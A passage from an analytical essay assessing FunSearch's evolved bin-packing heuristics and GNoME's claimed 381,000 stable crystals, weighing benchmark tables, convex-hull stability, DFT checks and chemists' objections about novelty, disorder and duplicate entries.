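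That reputation rests partly on an earlier theorem about items whose sizes are spread evenly between zero and some limit of at most half a bin. With high probability, first fit and best fit waste only a constant amount of space on such items, however many arrive. Herrmann and Pallez (2025) cite the theorem in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*.

FunSearch began with best fit and evolved a different rule for bins of capacity 150 and items with whole-number sizes spread evenly from 20 to 100. The code is a list of eleven conditions. Herrmann and Pallez worked out that it amounts to this:

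- If the item would leave 7 units or less in some bin, put it in one of the tightest of those bins.
- Otherwise, put it in the first bin that would still have more than 21 units free, and start a new bin if there is none.

The rule therefore never leaves a bin with 8 to 21 units free. Suppose an item of size 50 arrives when one bin has 62 units free and another has 80. Best fit puts it in the first bin, leaving 12 units that are wasted because no item is smaller than 20. The evolved rule puts it in the second bin, which leaves 30 units there and keeps the first bin's 62 units free for a later item of size 55 to 62.

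Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested the rule on four standard sets of 20 item streams each. They also evolved a separate rule for bins of capacity 100 and item sizes drawn from a Weibull distribution, here roughly bell-shaped with an average of about 40. The table gives the percentage of bins used beyond a lower limit that no packing can beat, even with all the items known in advance.

| Test streams | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch's rule |
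|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread, 120 items | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| Even spread, 250 items | 6.45% | 6.06% | 4.19% |
| Even spread, 500 items | 5.74% | 5.37% | 3.11% |
| Even spread, 1,000 items | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull, 10,000 items | 4.20% | 3.90% | 0.32% |
| Weibull, 100,000 items | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

With 1,000 evenly spread items, best fit uses about 420 bins and the evolved rule about 410.

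In the Weibull rows, the evolved rule's surplus is about a dozen bins at all three stream lengths, while best fit's grows from about 80 to about 1,500 as the stream gets longer. The evolved rule leaves some bins partly empty until items arrive that fit them well. This takes up roughly the same number of extra bins however long the stream is, whereas best fit keeps creating useless gaps. On a short stream, leaving bins partly empty may not save any overall. Herrmann and Pallez found that best fit was ahead on average when fewer than about 90 evenly spread items arrived.

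Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, ran both the list of conditions and the short rule that Romera-Paredes and colleagues print in the main text as an example. They found that the published scores for evenly spread items came from the list. The short rule also beats best fit on all four sets, but on 1,000 items it has a surplus of 3.84%, so it achieves less than half of the reported gain.

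### How far the packing rules generalise

All of this evidence comes from samples, but it is good evidence for the kinds of stream used in training. Ten separate runs of FunSearch on the Weibull problem all produced rules that beat best fit. *Data-Driven Discovery of Interpretable Kalman Filter Variants through Large Language Models* (2025), which used bin packing to test a similar search system, also found that FunSearch's rule beat best fit on all four standard sets.

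The rule evolved for evenly spread item sizes does not beat best fit in general. If every item has size 1, best fit fills each bin of capacity 150 completely. The evolved rule starts a new bin after 128 items, because one more would leave 21 units free, so it uses about 17% more bins. The rule relies on small gaps being useless, which is true only when small items are rare.

Changing the bin size can also reverse the result. *Evolution of Heuristics* (2024), which introduced a rival system, tested FunSearch's Weibull rule on 1,000 items with a bin capacity of 500 instead of 100. The rule did worse than both first fit and best fit.

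Sim and colleagues ran the broadest test. They tested five evolved rules, three of them from FunSearch, and five human-written rules on 6,064 streams from 12 collections. Best fit came first overall, using an average of 5.85% more bins than the lower limit. FunSearch's list of conditions came second, its short rule eighth and its Weibull rule last, with an average of 113% more bins than the limit. The Weibull rule was the worst of the ten on every collection, including one with a different Weibull distribution. Adjusting the numbers in the rules hardly helped.

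The evolved idea probably contributed little to the second-place rank of the list of conditions. Many of the collections have bin capacities of 1,000 or more, where a gap of 21 units is tiny, so on those the rule will usually place items as first fit does.

The idea can transfer if someone resets the numbers for each kind of stream. Herrmann and Pallez reduced it to a rule with two thresholds that accepts a fit if it is tight enough and otherwise keeps a generous amount of space free. On items of evenly spread sizes, thresholds of 5 and 24 used 0.71% fewer bins on average than FunSearch's list and 2.71% fewer than best fit. With other thresholds, the rule also slightly beat the evolved Weibull rule. Finding good thresholds took minutes on a laptop, and the approach also worked for other distributions with many items and few small ones.

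Herrmann and Pallez use this to dispute the claim that FunSearch made a discovery on an established open problem. They found no earlier study of online packing for these particular distributions, and suspect that nobody had thought the question important. They also dispute that the programs are self-explanatory. The Weibull rule avoids leaving gaps of less than about 20 units, but that number appears nowhere in its code, and they found it only by running experiments.

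Their objection to the word "discovery" is fair for bin packing, especially since Romera-Paredes and colleagues cite earlier evolved rules that beat best fit by remembering past items. The simplicity of the two-threshold rule is weaker evidence that FunSearch contributed little, because Herrmann and Pallez found that rule by studying FunSearch's rules. They also acknowledge that knowing best fit could be beaten may have helped them, as AlphaTensor's result had helped Kauers and Moosbauer.

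### A proved record and a conditional rule

FunSearch used the same loop for both problems, and the scorer counted correctly in both, but the cap set result is stronger. A valid set with 512 points proves that such a set exists, which is the whole claim. The bin packing claim is about streams that nobody has seen yet, while the scorer counted the bins used on only a few training streams.

The 512-point set replaced a record that experts had not proved, or generally believed, to be the best possible. The packing rule, by contrast, contradicts advice that people follow every day. That advice is still sound for someone who doesn't know what sizes to expect, but someone who expects a long stream with few small items has good reason to depart from it.

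A proof could strengthen the evidence for the packing result. It would have to assume a specific distribution of item sizes and show that the rule's expected surplus stays below best fit's as the stream grows, much as the earlier theorem does for best fit and small items. Neither Romera-Paredes and colleagues nor Herrmann and Pallez offer such a proof.

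## GNoME's prediction of 381,000 stable crystals in November 2023

No program can determine whether a crystal that nobody has made would be stable as exactly as FunSearch's scorer could count points and bins. GNoME, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2023, therefore used an approximate scorer, the quantum calculation known as density functional theory (DFT). *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) reports 2.2 million crystal structures that were stable compared with everything in earlier databases. When the team also compared these structures with one another, 381,000 were still stable. Adding the earlier crystals that were still stable brought the total to 421,000, up from 48,000.

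That is 8.8 times as many. Merchant and colleagues call the increase "almost an order of magnitude" in one passage and "more than an order of magnitude" in their conclusion. They also write that many of the 2.2 million structures "escaped previous human chemical intuition".

### Formation energy and the convex hull

A crystal's formation energy is the change in energy when it forms from its pure elements. *Phase Diagrams (PDs)*, from the Materials Project, an open database of calculated crystals, gives the calculation for barium titanate, BaTiO3. The formation energy per atom is the energy of the compound minus the energies of one barium, one titanium and three oxygen atoms in their pure elements, all divided by five, the number of atoms. A negative result means that the compound has less energy than the elements.

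A crystal with less energy than its separate elements can still be unstable, because a mix of other substances may have even less energy, which would put the crystal above the convex hull. Suppose elements A and B have energy 0 and the only known compound, AB, has an energy of −1.0 electronvolts (eV) per atom. Four atoms in the proportions of A3B could form one unit of AB and leave two atoms of A, with a total energy of −2.0 eV, or −0.50 eV per atom. A new A3B crystal therefore has to be below −0.50 eV per atom to count as stable, as a candidate at −0.52 would be.

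Now suppose someone finds A2B at −0.70 eV per atom. The same four atoms could form one unit of A2B and leave one atom of A, for a total of −2.1 eV.

| Known compounds | Best mix for A3B | Hull at A3B, eV per atom | Candidate at −0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | AB and two atoms of A | −0.50 | 0.02 below, so stable |
| AB and A2B | A2B and one atom of A | −0.525 | 0.005 above, so unstable |

A candidate can drop off the hull without any change in its own energy, because newly found crystals can lower the hull. This is how 2.2 million structures shrank to 381,000. All of them lay below the hull that the team had drawn from earlier materials, but other GNoME crystals displaced most of them. Among structures with the same formula, only the one with the lowest energy can stay on the hull. GNoME's crystals also displaced at least 5,000 earlier materials, and Merchant and colleagues expect future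 discoveries to displace some of GNoME's.

A crystal is stable only if no other material or mix of materials with the same overall composition has lower energy, and that includes materials nobody has thought of. Calculations on the crystal alone therefore can't prove that it is stable, though finding a single lower-energy alternative would show that it isn't.

The count also depends on very small energy differences. According to Google DeepMind's *Materials Discovery* (2023), the page that accompanies the data, the company extended the release in August 2024 to every crystal within one milli-electronvolt (meV, a thousandth of an electronvolt) per atom of the hull, raising the total to more than 520,000. DFT is not accurate to 1 meV, so it can't determine on which side of the hull these extra 140,000 or so crystals belong. Merchant and colleagues have some evidence that their list isn't mostly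 such borderline cases. They compared its four-element crystals with those in the Materials Project and found a similar spread of distances from competing mixtures.

DeepMind's announcement, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023), leads with the larger number, 2.2 million, and equates it to "nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge". Computational searches had added 28,000 stable materials in the previous decade, or 2,800 a year, and the 800 years probably comes from dividing 2.2 million by 2,800, which gives 786. But those 28,000 were on the convex hull when they were found, so the matching GNoME figure is 381,000, which gives about 136 years. The pace had also picked up. Outside GNoME, the number of stable crystals rose from 35,000 to 48,000 between 2021 and 2023, and at that rate 381,000 would take around 60 years.

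### How GNoME proposed and filtered crystals

GNoME proposed crystals in two ways. One was to take known crystals from two databases, the Materials Project and the Open Quantum Materials Database, and swap some elements for others. Earlier programs usually replaced every atom of an element, but GNoME could also replace only some of them. For example, a crystal of the type A2B2O6 could become A2BB′O6, with a new element B′ in half of the B positions. To limit the number of combinations, the program treated positions that are equivalent by symmetry as a group. About 61% of the 381,000 crystals trace back to a partial replacement.

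The substitutions produced more than a billion candidates, far too many for DFT, so a graph network filtered them first. The network represents a crystal as a set of atoms and links those less than 4 ångström apart. It updates the numbers that describe each atom using those of the atoms linked to it, repeats this a few times and then estimates the crystal's energy.

A crystal with new elements usually has the wrong volume, since the new atoms are larger or smaller than the old ones. The team therefore had the network estimate the energy at 20 volumes, from 80% to 120% of the original, and kept the lowest estimate. They trained ten networks and used the median of their estimates. The filter allowed a margin of 50 meV per atom, so that it would discard few stable crystals, and passed on only the best structure for each formula.

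The team then used DFT to shift the atoms of each remaining candidate into a nearby low-energy arrangement and calculate its energy. The results became training data for the next round, and the stable crystals became starting points for further substitutions. The team repeated this cycle six times.

The other method started with only a chemical formula, from which a separate network estimated how close a crystal would be to stability. If the estimate was within 50 meV per atom of stability, a program generated 100 random arrangements of the atoms, each with some symmetry and a plausible volume. DFT calculations then adjusted each arrangement to lower its energy.

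For some formulas, only a few of the 100 calculations finished, and the lowest energy among them was often too high because the search had barely started. A network trained on these results would underrate good formulas. Merchant and colleagues trained the formula network only on formulas with at least ten finished calculations, which reduced its error to 40 meV per atom and made its predictions useful for finding new crystals.

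### Relaxing the rules of substitution and charge balance

Earlier searches used chemists' rules to limit the number of candidates. One common method used a statistical model of which ions replace one another in known crystals, and penalized candidates that needed rare or unseen swaps. Merchant and colleagues removed that penalty by setting the minimum weight of a swap to zero.

The GNoME team also relaxed the charge-balance rule. The strict version excludes Li15Si4, their example, because fifteen lithium atoms at +1 give +15 and four silicon atoms at −4 give −16. In GNoME's version for formulas, up to two elements may have an average charge between two neighbouring values on a list of common charges, which also includes 0 for metallic forms. Silicon can then average −3.75, and the formula balances. Mg2O, which also fails the strict rule, balances if magnesium averages +1. The relaxed rule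 therefore excludes far fewer formulas, and more of the selection depends on the energy calculation.

Li15Si4 is a real compound that plays an important part in the charging of silicon battery electrodes. In *Stabilizing the phase Li15Si4 through lithium-aluminum substitution in Li15-xAlxSi4*, Zeilinger, Baran and colleagues (2013) reported growing single crystals of it and confirmed that it is metastable. It gives off heat as it decomposes at around 200 °C, although the process is slow below 400 °C. An accurate hull would probably exclude it too, so a search that keeps only crystals on the hull could reject it even after relaxing the charge rule. Diamond, a more familiar example, also exists even though another form of carbon has lower energy.

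For partial substitutions, the team at first required the new formula to balance with common charges, but they later dropped the requirement because it limited the number of candidates. A formula such as TbSmF30, one of the compositions chemists later called doubtful, could then reach the energy calculation without passing any test of charge.

Strict charge balance rejects many real crystals, so there was a good case for relaxing it. But doing so lets through a larger proportion of bad candidates, which must then be filtered out using DFT, an approximate method.

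The phrase about human chemical intuition is based mainly on a comparison with these earlier, more restricted searches. Merchant and colleagues count more than 45,500 new structure types, compared with 8,000 in the Materials Project, and argue that replacing whole elements in known structures could not have produced them. They also found many more crystals with over four elements, which earlier searches had struggled to find because there were so many possible combinations. This is good evidence that GNoME covered possibilities that earlier searches had not. It doesn't show that chemists would have judged the crystals impossible, the way Go commentators judged move 37 a mistake, because no chemist had ever considered most of them.

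### What the error and hit rates measure

The first network learned from about 69,000 materials in a 2018 copy of the Materials Project. Both kinds of search improved greatly over the six rounds:

| Measure | At the start | After six rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average energy error of the structure network | 21 meV per atom | 11 meV per atom |
| Hit rate when the structure is given | under 6% | above 80% |
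| Hit rate when only the formula is given | under 3% | 33% |

The hit rate is the share of the network's predictions of stability that DFT confirmed. Merchant and colleagues compare the 33% with about 1% in earlier work. To keep near-copies of the training data from affecting the error figures, they placed all structures with the same formula together in either the training set or the test set. The network also gave useful predictions for crystals with five or more elements, although its training data included none.

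The average error of 11 meV is more than twice the candidate's distance above the hull in the worked example, which was 5 meV. Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to evaluate machine learning crystal stability predictions*, warn that an accurate model can still wrongly call many crystals stable if its candidates lie close to the hull. The hit rate, or the share of stable predictions that are correct, is therefore a better measure of a filter than average error. In their tests, one version of a model had a smaller average error than another (113 meV against 138) but a lower hit rate (39% against 44%).

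Merchant and colleagues used the Materials Project's hull, not the updated one, to decide whether a crystal was a hit. A crystal like A3B in the example therefore remains a hit even after A2B has displaced it. Riebesell and colleagues chose the same convention for their benchmark because, with a moving hull, every new crystal could turn an earlier success into a failure. They acknowledge that this convention could overstate a model's performance.

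The 80% hit rate measures how efficiently the search used computing, not the share of the 381,000 predictions that are correct, since all 381,000 crystals had passed the DFT calculation. If that calculation is wrong about a crystal, a network that perfectly predicts the DFT result will be wrong too.

### Matches with crystals that people had made

Merchant and colleagues searched the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD) in January 2023 for crystals that matched GNoME's predictions and found 736. Merchant and Cubuk state that outside researchers had made all 736 "in concurrent work", and say this demonstrates that the predictions "accurately reflect reality".

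Only 184 of the 736 were discovered since the project began, according to the paper's methods section. Chemists had presumably made the other 552 earlier, and the databases that GNoME started from lacked them. They are still a fair test of whether the search can find a real structure that it wasn't given.

The comparison began with 4,235 formulas that appeared both in the ICSD and among GNoME's materials, and the team could read the structures for 4,180 of them. The predicted and experimental structures matched for 736 of these, about 18%. A mismatch leaves a prediction unconfirmed but doesn't prove it wrong, because one formula can have several crystal forms, the team had rounded the formulas to whole numbers, and disorder in a real crystal can prevent a match with an ordered prediction. For such reasons, Merchant and colleagues regard 736 as a lower bound.

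The matches also provide little information about the crystals that nobody has made, which are more than 99% of the list. The ICSD records compounds that people chose to make and succeeded in making, but not failed attempts. A list on which chemists could make every crystal could therefore contain the same 736 matches as a list on which they could make only one in ten. The matches are evidence that GNoME finds many of the crystals that can be made, but they don't measure how many of its predictions can't be made.

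Agreement was closer with newer Materials Project entries. Of 3,182 formulas that the project had added since the team took its copy, 2,202 were also in GNoME's database, and 91% of those had the same structure. But many Materials Project entries are themselves calculations. *Accelerated data-driven materials science with the Materials Project* (Horton, Huck and colleagues, 2025) describes how the project has extended its coverage by substituting likely ions into known structures. Two searches that use similar substitutions and the same kind of energy calculation will often agree whether or not the crystal can exist. The agreement is therefore better evidence that GNoME finds the structure with the lowest calculated energy than that the crystal can be made.

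### Recalculation with a more accurate functional

DFT relies on a functional, a formula that approximates how electrons affect one another. GNoME used a fast one called PBE. Since the search selected crystals with low PBE energies, it might have favoured crystals whose energies PBE underestimates. To test this, Merchant and colleagues recalculated some of the crystals with r2SCAN, a more accurate functional that took about five times as long.

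Of the crystals with two or three elements, 84% remained stable, as did 86.8% of the four-element crystals tested. The comparable figure for the Materials Project's crystals was about 90%. The search may therefore have exploited PBE's errors a little, but most of its results don't depend on them. If the untested crystals behaved like the tested ones, about 50,000 to 60,000 of the 381,000 would no longer count as stable. This estimate is uncertain because the percentages don't cover crystals with five or more elements, for which earlier data were scarcest.

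This is the most informative of the team's tests, because it applied to crystals whether or not anyone had made them. But the team used both functionals on the same idealised crystal, perfectly ordered and at absolute zero. If heat or disorder would favour a different structure, PBE and r2SCAN can agree and both be misleading. Riebesell and colleagues add that in calculations on small repeating units, atoms can settle in positions from which a slight push would send them to a lower energy. Calculating the crystal's vibrations would reveal this, but people often consider that too computationally demanding for large searches. Merchant and colleagues themselves list vibrations, disorder and whether anyone can make the crystals as open problems.

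The Materials Project has been adding GNoME's crystals with energies calculated using r2SCAN. In *Number of materials in GNoME Explorer*, its staff told Ballmer that about 119,000 of the 381,000 had initially proved stable with r2SCAN and would be added first. The Materials Project's *Database Versions* lists 117,000 as released by June 2026, with the rest to follow. The other 264,000 have not necessarily failed the r2SCAN test, so these figures do not show a success rate of 31%.

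Merchant and colleagues do not report trying to make a random sample of the 381,000 crystals, which would have tested the list directly. In its announcement, DeepMind instead cited A-Lab, a robot laboratory whose results other chemists soon disputed. A-Lab took its targets from the Materials Project and used GNoME's stability estimates as a guide, so even undisputed successes there would not have shown what share of GNoME's crystals anyone can make.

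## The objections to GNoME's crystals, 2024 to 2026

In April 2024, less than five months after DeepMind announced GNoME, the materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri published a review of its list of crystals. They reported "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once credible, novel and useful. Other researchers later tested the listed crystals for disorder and counted the list's duplicate files. The objections weaken the claim that the crystals are new much more than the claim that they are stable.

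### How the review sampled the list

Cheetham and Seshadri read the first 250 of 2,047 entries in GNoME Explorer, an archive on the Materials Project's website, looking for obvious problems. They then picked ten entries at random from the full list, which had 384,870 at the time, and searched the ICSD for known relatives of each. They also counted radioactive elements and types of symmetry across the whole list.

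The 250 entries show which kinds of error the list contains, but not how common each kind is, because the two chemists were looking for problems and the archive holds less than 1% of the list. The ten random entries allow a rough estimate. The counts across the whole list have no sampling error.

### Entries that are probably unstable

The clearest failure is TbSmF30, which breaks the rules of valence. Its predicted structure contains many fluorine molecules (F2), some isolated and others linking the groups of atoms around the metals. Cheetham and Seshadri know of no fluoride with either feature and consider both highly improbable at normal pressure.

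They suspect that such entries arise because the energy of a gas is difficult to calculate alongside that of a solid. At +3, terbium and samarium together need only six of the 30 fluorine atoms, so the obvious competing mix is TbF3, SmF3 and 12 molecules of fluorine gas. If a calculation puts the energy of the gas 10 meV per atom too high, the 24 atoms of gas make the mix's energy 240 meV too high, or 7.5 meV for each of the 32 atoms. A crystal that is really 5 meV per atom above the convex hull would then appear to be below it.

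Heat makes such a crystal even less likely, because a gas gains much more entropy than a solid does, which favours releasing the fluorine. A calculation at absolute zero leaves out this effect.

In 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'* (2024), the chemist Robert Palgrave gives the example of H2O11, another GNoME prediction. Two hydrogen atoms at +1 balance one oxygen atom at −2, which leaves ten oxygen atoms unbalanced. Palgrave says most high school students could see that the formula looks wrong, and concludes that nobody had done basic quality control.

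These entries are good evidence that the energy calculation sometimes fails where a simple chemical rule would have worked. But neither Palgrave nor the review counts them, so they don't show what share of the list is unstable. The better guide to that share is still the GNoME team's own recalculation with a more accurate functional, in which about 15% of the tested crystals no longer came out as stable.

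### Ten random entries and their known relatives

Cheetham and Seshadri found a known crystal with a closely related structure for all ten random entries. Four of them show how close the relatives are:

| GNoME's entry | Known relative | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Hf4Ir8N4NbZr11 | Zr4Ir2N | Hafnium and niobium replace some of the zirconium |
| Cu8P4SrTm | CaCu4P2 | Strontium and thulium replace calcium |
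| Ac4P8S28Tl8 | La2P4S14Rb4 | Actinium replaces lanthanum, and thallium replaces rubidium |
| Ga2Nb20Os8 | Ge3.9Nb20.4Rh5.9 | Gallium and osmium replace germanium and rhodium |

Grouping the similar metals makes the first formula look less exotic. It has 16 atoms of hafnium, niobium and zirconium combined, 8 of iridium and 4 of nitrogen, the same proportions as Zr4Ir2N. Hafnium and zirconium are so alike that they would almost certainly share sites, and niobium probably would too in a compound this rich in metal.

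The charges in the copper compound also don't balance. In CaCu4P2, calcium at +2 and four copper atoms at +1 each balance two phosphorus atoms at −3 each. In GNoME's version, strontium at +2, thulium at +3 and eight copper atoms at +1 each add up to +13, but four phosphorus atoms provide only −12. Cheetham and Seshadri think it unlikely that the compound could take up the extra electron.

They were more impressed by Ga2Nb20Os8, the only one of the ten with the same symmetry as its relative. It belongs to a versatile family of alloys in which different metals can share sites, and they credit GNoME with finding a new composition in that family.

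A sample of ten is too small to show that nearly every entry has a known relative. If 26% of the list had no known relative, a random sample of ten would still miss all of those entries about 5% of the time, so the result is compatible with as many as 100,000 structurally new entries. Merchant and colleagues counted 45,500 new structure types. If each accounts for at least one crystal on the list, they cover at least 12% of it, and a random sample of ten would miss them all about 28% of the time.

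Cheetham and Seshadri nevertheless expect few of the 45,500 structure types to be truly new, because chemists rarely find a new type. The count may also be inflated, since a known structure can look like a new type when similar elements occupy separate sites.

### Why heat mixes similar elements

The review's main physical objection is that GNoME separates elements that would mix in a real crystal. For example, its entry TbSmSeO2 puts terbium and samarium on different sites, although both ions have a +3 charge and are nearly the same size (0.92 and 0.96 ångström). In a real crystal, they would almost certainly be spread randomly over the same sites, giving the structure of La2SeO2, known since 1960.

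DFT calculations favour order partly because they use a small repeating unit in which every site holds one particular element. They also apply to absolute zero, where the arrangement with the lowest energy is the most stable, however small its advantage. At higher temperatures, the most stable structure is the one with the lowest value of energy minus temperature times entropy, and entropy is higher when the atoms can be arranged in more ways.

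Suppose two elements share *N* sites equally. Each site can hold either element, so there are roughly 2<sup>*N*</sup> arrangements, compared with one for perfect order. The entropy is *k* times the natural logarithm of the number of arrangements, where *k*, Boltzmann's constant, is 0.0862 meV per kelvin. This gives *k* ln 2 per site, and at 1,000 K the advantage of mixing is

1,000 × 0.0862 × 0.693 ≈ 60 meV per site.

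In TbSmSeO2, two of the five atoms are on sites that terbium and samarium could share. At 1,000 K, the entropy from mixing the two metals would lower the free energy by 2 × 60 / 5 = 24 meV per atom. The metals stay ordered at that temperature only if mixing them would raise the internal energy by more than that.

In 2026, Song and colleagues calculated how much scrambling similar elements raises a crystal's energy. They took 23 GNoME entries that contained similar elements, such as two rare earths or zirconium and hafnium, and used DFT to find the energy of every distinct arrangement of these elements. They did the same for ten crystals known from experiment. Scrambling raised the energy by a median of 0.1 meV per atom in the GNoME entries and 36 meV per atom in the experimentally known crystals.

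In a compound with the proportions of TbSmSeO2, the metals would stay ordered only below about 4 K if disordering them took 0.1 meV per atom, but up to about 1,500 K if it took 36 meV per atom. This simple estimate ignores partial order. By Song and colleagues' own estimate, the order would break down below room temperature in 18 of the 23 GNoME entries and in none of the ten real crystals.

Elements in a crystal often occupy separate sites when they differ chemically, and sometimes even when they are similar. The review mentions YRh2Si, an ordered version of a structure in which GNoME had placed dysprosium and holmium on separate sites. Rhodium and silicon differ enough to occupy separate sites, but dysprosium and holmium almost certainly don't.

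Disorder rarely means that a composition is unstable, because mixing lowers the crystal's free energy and so makes it more stable. Someone who tried to make TbSmSeO2 might well obtain a crystal with those elements in those proportions, though heat can also favour a competing disordered crystal. But a disordered crystal doesn't have the particular structure that GNoME predicted, and it usually isn't new.

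Assigning similar elements to separate sites also inflates the count of new crystals. GNoME lists TbHo2Tm9Co4, in which terbium, holmium and thulium have separate sites. The formula has 12 atoms of these three elements to 4 of cobalt, the same 3:1 ratio as in a compound that chemists have made with most of the rare earths. The review calls 14 rare earths and yttrium chemically similar. Three elements can be chosen from these 15 in 455 ways, and each choice allows many proportions. If the elements mix freely, all of these formulas belong to a continuous range of compositions with one known structure.

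### How much of the list is affected

Artificial ordering shows up as lower symmetry in a crystal. If two elements share a set of sites at random, those sites are equivalent on average, but giving each element its own sites removes that equivalence. Crystallographers classify symmetry by space group, the full set of rotations, reflections and shifts that leave a crystal unchanged.

The two most common space groups in the ICSD each account for about 8% of its structures. Cheetham and Seshadri found that these groups account for only 1.56% and 0.7% of GNoME's list. GNoME's four most common groups make up about 35% of the list, and all four lack a centre of inversion, a point through which every atom can be reflected onto an identical one. Only one of the 24 most common groups in the ICSD lacks such a centre, and it accounts for about 1% of structures.

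Incomplete calculations could also lower the symmetry by leaving atoms slightly out of place. Song and colleagues tested this explanation by letting the atoms in 20 GNoME structures shift to lower-energy positions. The median energy drop was only 0.1 meV per atom, so misplaced atoms are unlikely to be the main cause of the low symmetry.

They then estimated how often artificial ordering was responsible. In a random sample of 5,000 released GNoME structures, 40.6% had an unusually large share of distinct sites, compared with about 8% of real crystals. Of 150 such GNoME structures, 113 contained a pair of similar elements. When the researchers gave both elements in each pair the same label, without moving any atoms, 78% of the 113 fell within the normal range. If these samples are representative, artificial ordering gives about 24% of GNoME's structures too many distinct sites. The share with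 any artificial ordering may be higher, because a structure can have it and still have a normal share of distinct sites.

In *AI-Driven Expansion and Application of the Alexandria Database*, Cavignac, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) report a much higher figure, using a machine-learning model trained on experimental data to predict from the formula alone whether a compound would be disordered. In each range, the lower figure comes from a stricter threshold and the upper figure from a looser one.

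| Collection | Share predicted to be disordered |
|---|---|
| ICSD | 35% |
| Materials Project | 25–31% |
| Alexandria | 37–43% |
| GNoME | 80–84% |
| Alexandria, three-element crystals only | 35–39% |
| GNoME, three-element crystals only | 59–65% |

Most crystals on GNoME's list contain four or five elements, which makes them more prone to disorder, but the last two rows show that this explains only part of the difference. Alexandria is a rival database, so Cavignac and colleagues have a stake in the comparison. The model also can't predict whether a particular ordering would survive, because its input doesn't include the structure.

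Even if the model is right, about 61,000 to 76,000 of the 381,000 crystals (16–20%) would be ordered. That is more than the 48,000 stable crystals in the earlier databases, but far from an eightfold increase.

Disordered relatives also make novelty harder to check, since a search for matching structures can miss them. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) reports that manual inspection linked many GNoME structures to plausible disordered parents in the ICSD. *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026) concludes that a predicted ordered crystal should not automatically count as new if it is related to a known disordered one in this way.

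### Duplicate files

Some entries in GNoME's list duplicate others. In *The importance of definitions in crystallography*, Anosova, Kurlin and Senechal (2024) compared the files of 384,398 GNoME crystals. Each file gives the dimensions and angles of the repeating unit and the position of every atom in it. The researchers found four files that were identical character by character and listed more than a thousand identical pairs.

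Later counts seem to disagree. Widdowson and Kurlin (2024), in *Continuous Invariant-Based Maps of the Cambridge Structural Database*, give 1,089 pairs and 43 triples besides the group of four. Chawla (2025), in *Duplicate structures haunt crystallography databases*, an article for the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News*, gives 1,224 pairs. The numbers agree if the larger one includes every pair within the triples and the group of four:

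| Size of group | Groups | Pairs within the groups | Surplus files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical files | 1,089 | 1,089 | 1,089 |
| Three identical files | 43 | 129 | 86 |
| Four identical files | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 1,133 | 1,224 | 1,178 |

The exact duplicates are an embarrassing lapse in quality control, but removing the surplus copies would shorten the list by only about 0.3%.

More strangely, some files have identical numbers but different elements. Anosova and colleagues count 1,481 pairs that match if the elements are ignored. In one group of nine, every dimension and coordinate agrees to the last decimal place, but the formulas differ by one or two atoms, often with dysprosium, yttrium, holmium and terbium swapped. Widdowson told Chawla that the simulation should have moved the atoms after a substitution, producing near-duplicates rather than exact ones. Something probably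 went wrong when the team calculated or saved these structures. The tiny energy drops that Song and colleagues found suggest that such failures are uncommon.

Chawla also reports an estimate by Kurlin's group that more than 10% of GNoME's stable crystals may be near-duplicates of existing ones. The group's method lists the distances from each atom to its nearest neighbours and measures how much the lists for two crystals differ. It ignores the elements, so two different compounds can count as near-duplicates. Replacing one rare earth with another often changes the distances very little, and the result may still be a compound that nobody has made. The estimate is evidence that many entries are minor variations, but it doesn't show that 10% of them are errors.

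The curators of the Cambridge Structural Database, a collection of more than 1.4 million measured crystals, defend its repeated structures, though not repeats in a list like GNoME's. Kurlin's group had reported 8,343 near-duplicates in the collection. In February 2026, Johnson, Bruno and colleagues replied in *Duplicate Dilemma* that the database records every published measurement, and that scientists often measure the same compound again at another temperature or with a better instrument. They contrast this with a computed database of new crystals, where one wouldn't expect repeats.

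The curators agree that an exact match between different compounds can indicate a problem. After Kurlin's group found five such pairs in the curators' database, the curators and the journals investigated, and three structures were updated or retracted. Kurlin takes a stricter view in *Duplicate dilemma* (2026), arguing that any two real measurements should differ at least slightly, so near-identical data call for an explanation. The two sides have little to disagree about on GNoME's list, because a repeated file there adds no measurement and no new crystal.

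### Radioactive compounds and the word "material"

Cheetham and Seshadri counted 18,138 entries that contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, or 4.7% of the list. These elements are radioactive and available only in tiny amounts. A ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium. Another 23,529 entries contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium, which brings the total to almost 11%.

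This objection concerns usefulness. A DFT calculation ignores radioactive decay, and its prediction that actinium and phosphate would form a stable crystal could be correct. The prediction would also be unsurprising, since the known actinium compounds have the same structures as those of lanthanum.

The review also questions the usefulness of the lithium compounds that Merchant and colleagues proposed as battery electrolytes. Many contain large, easily distorted ions such as telluride or iodide. These let lithium move freely, but they usually break down at the voltages a battery needs. Oxides and fluorides withstand the voltage but hold lithium more tightly.

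Cheetham and Seshadri's final objection is to the phrase "stable materials known to humanity", which they point out leaves out polymers, glasses and composites. They also regard the listed compounds as proposed compounds, not new materials, because nobody has shown a function for any of them. This is a fair description of the list, but it isn't evidence against any individual prediction of stability.

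Leslie Schoop, another chemist who spoke to 404 Media, questions whether the field needs a longer list of crystals. Chemists already know of roughly 50,000 inorganic crystals, by Schoop's count, but have measured the properties of only a fraction of them.

### DeepMind's reply and the compounds made since

DeepMind told 404 Media in April 2024 that it stood by all the claims in its paper. It said that placing different elements in known structures was part of the design, and that scientists around the world had independently made hundreds of the predicted materials.

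The reply about design is reasonable, since most of GNoME's crystals came from substitutions and chemists have found many useful compounds the same way. But making it means conceding much of the objection about novelty, and it fits poorly with DeepMind's emphasis on crystals that had escaped human intuition.

The "hundreds" presumably refers to the 736 matches in the ICSD, most of them compounds that chemists had made before the project began. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) lists 17 GNoME structures that matched recently made crystals. These matches don't show that GNoME led anyone to a compound.

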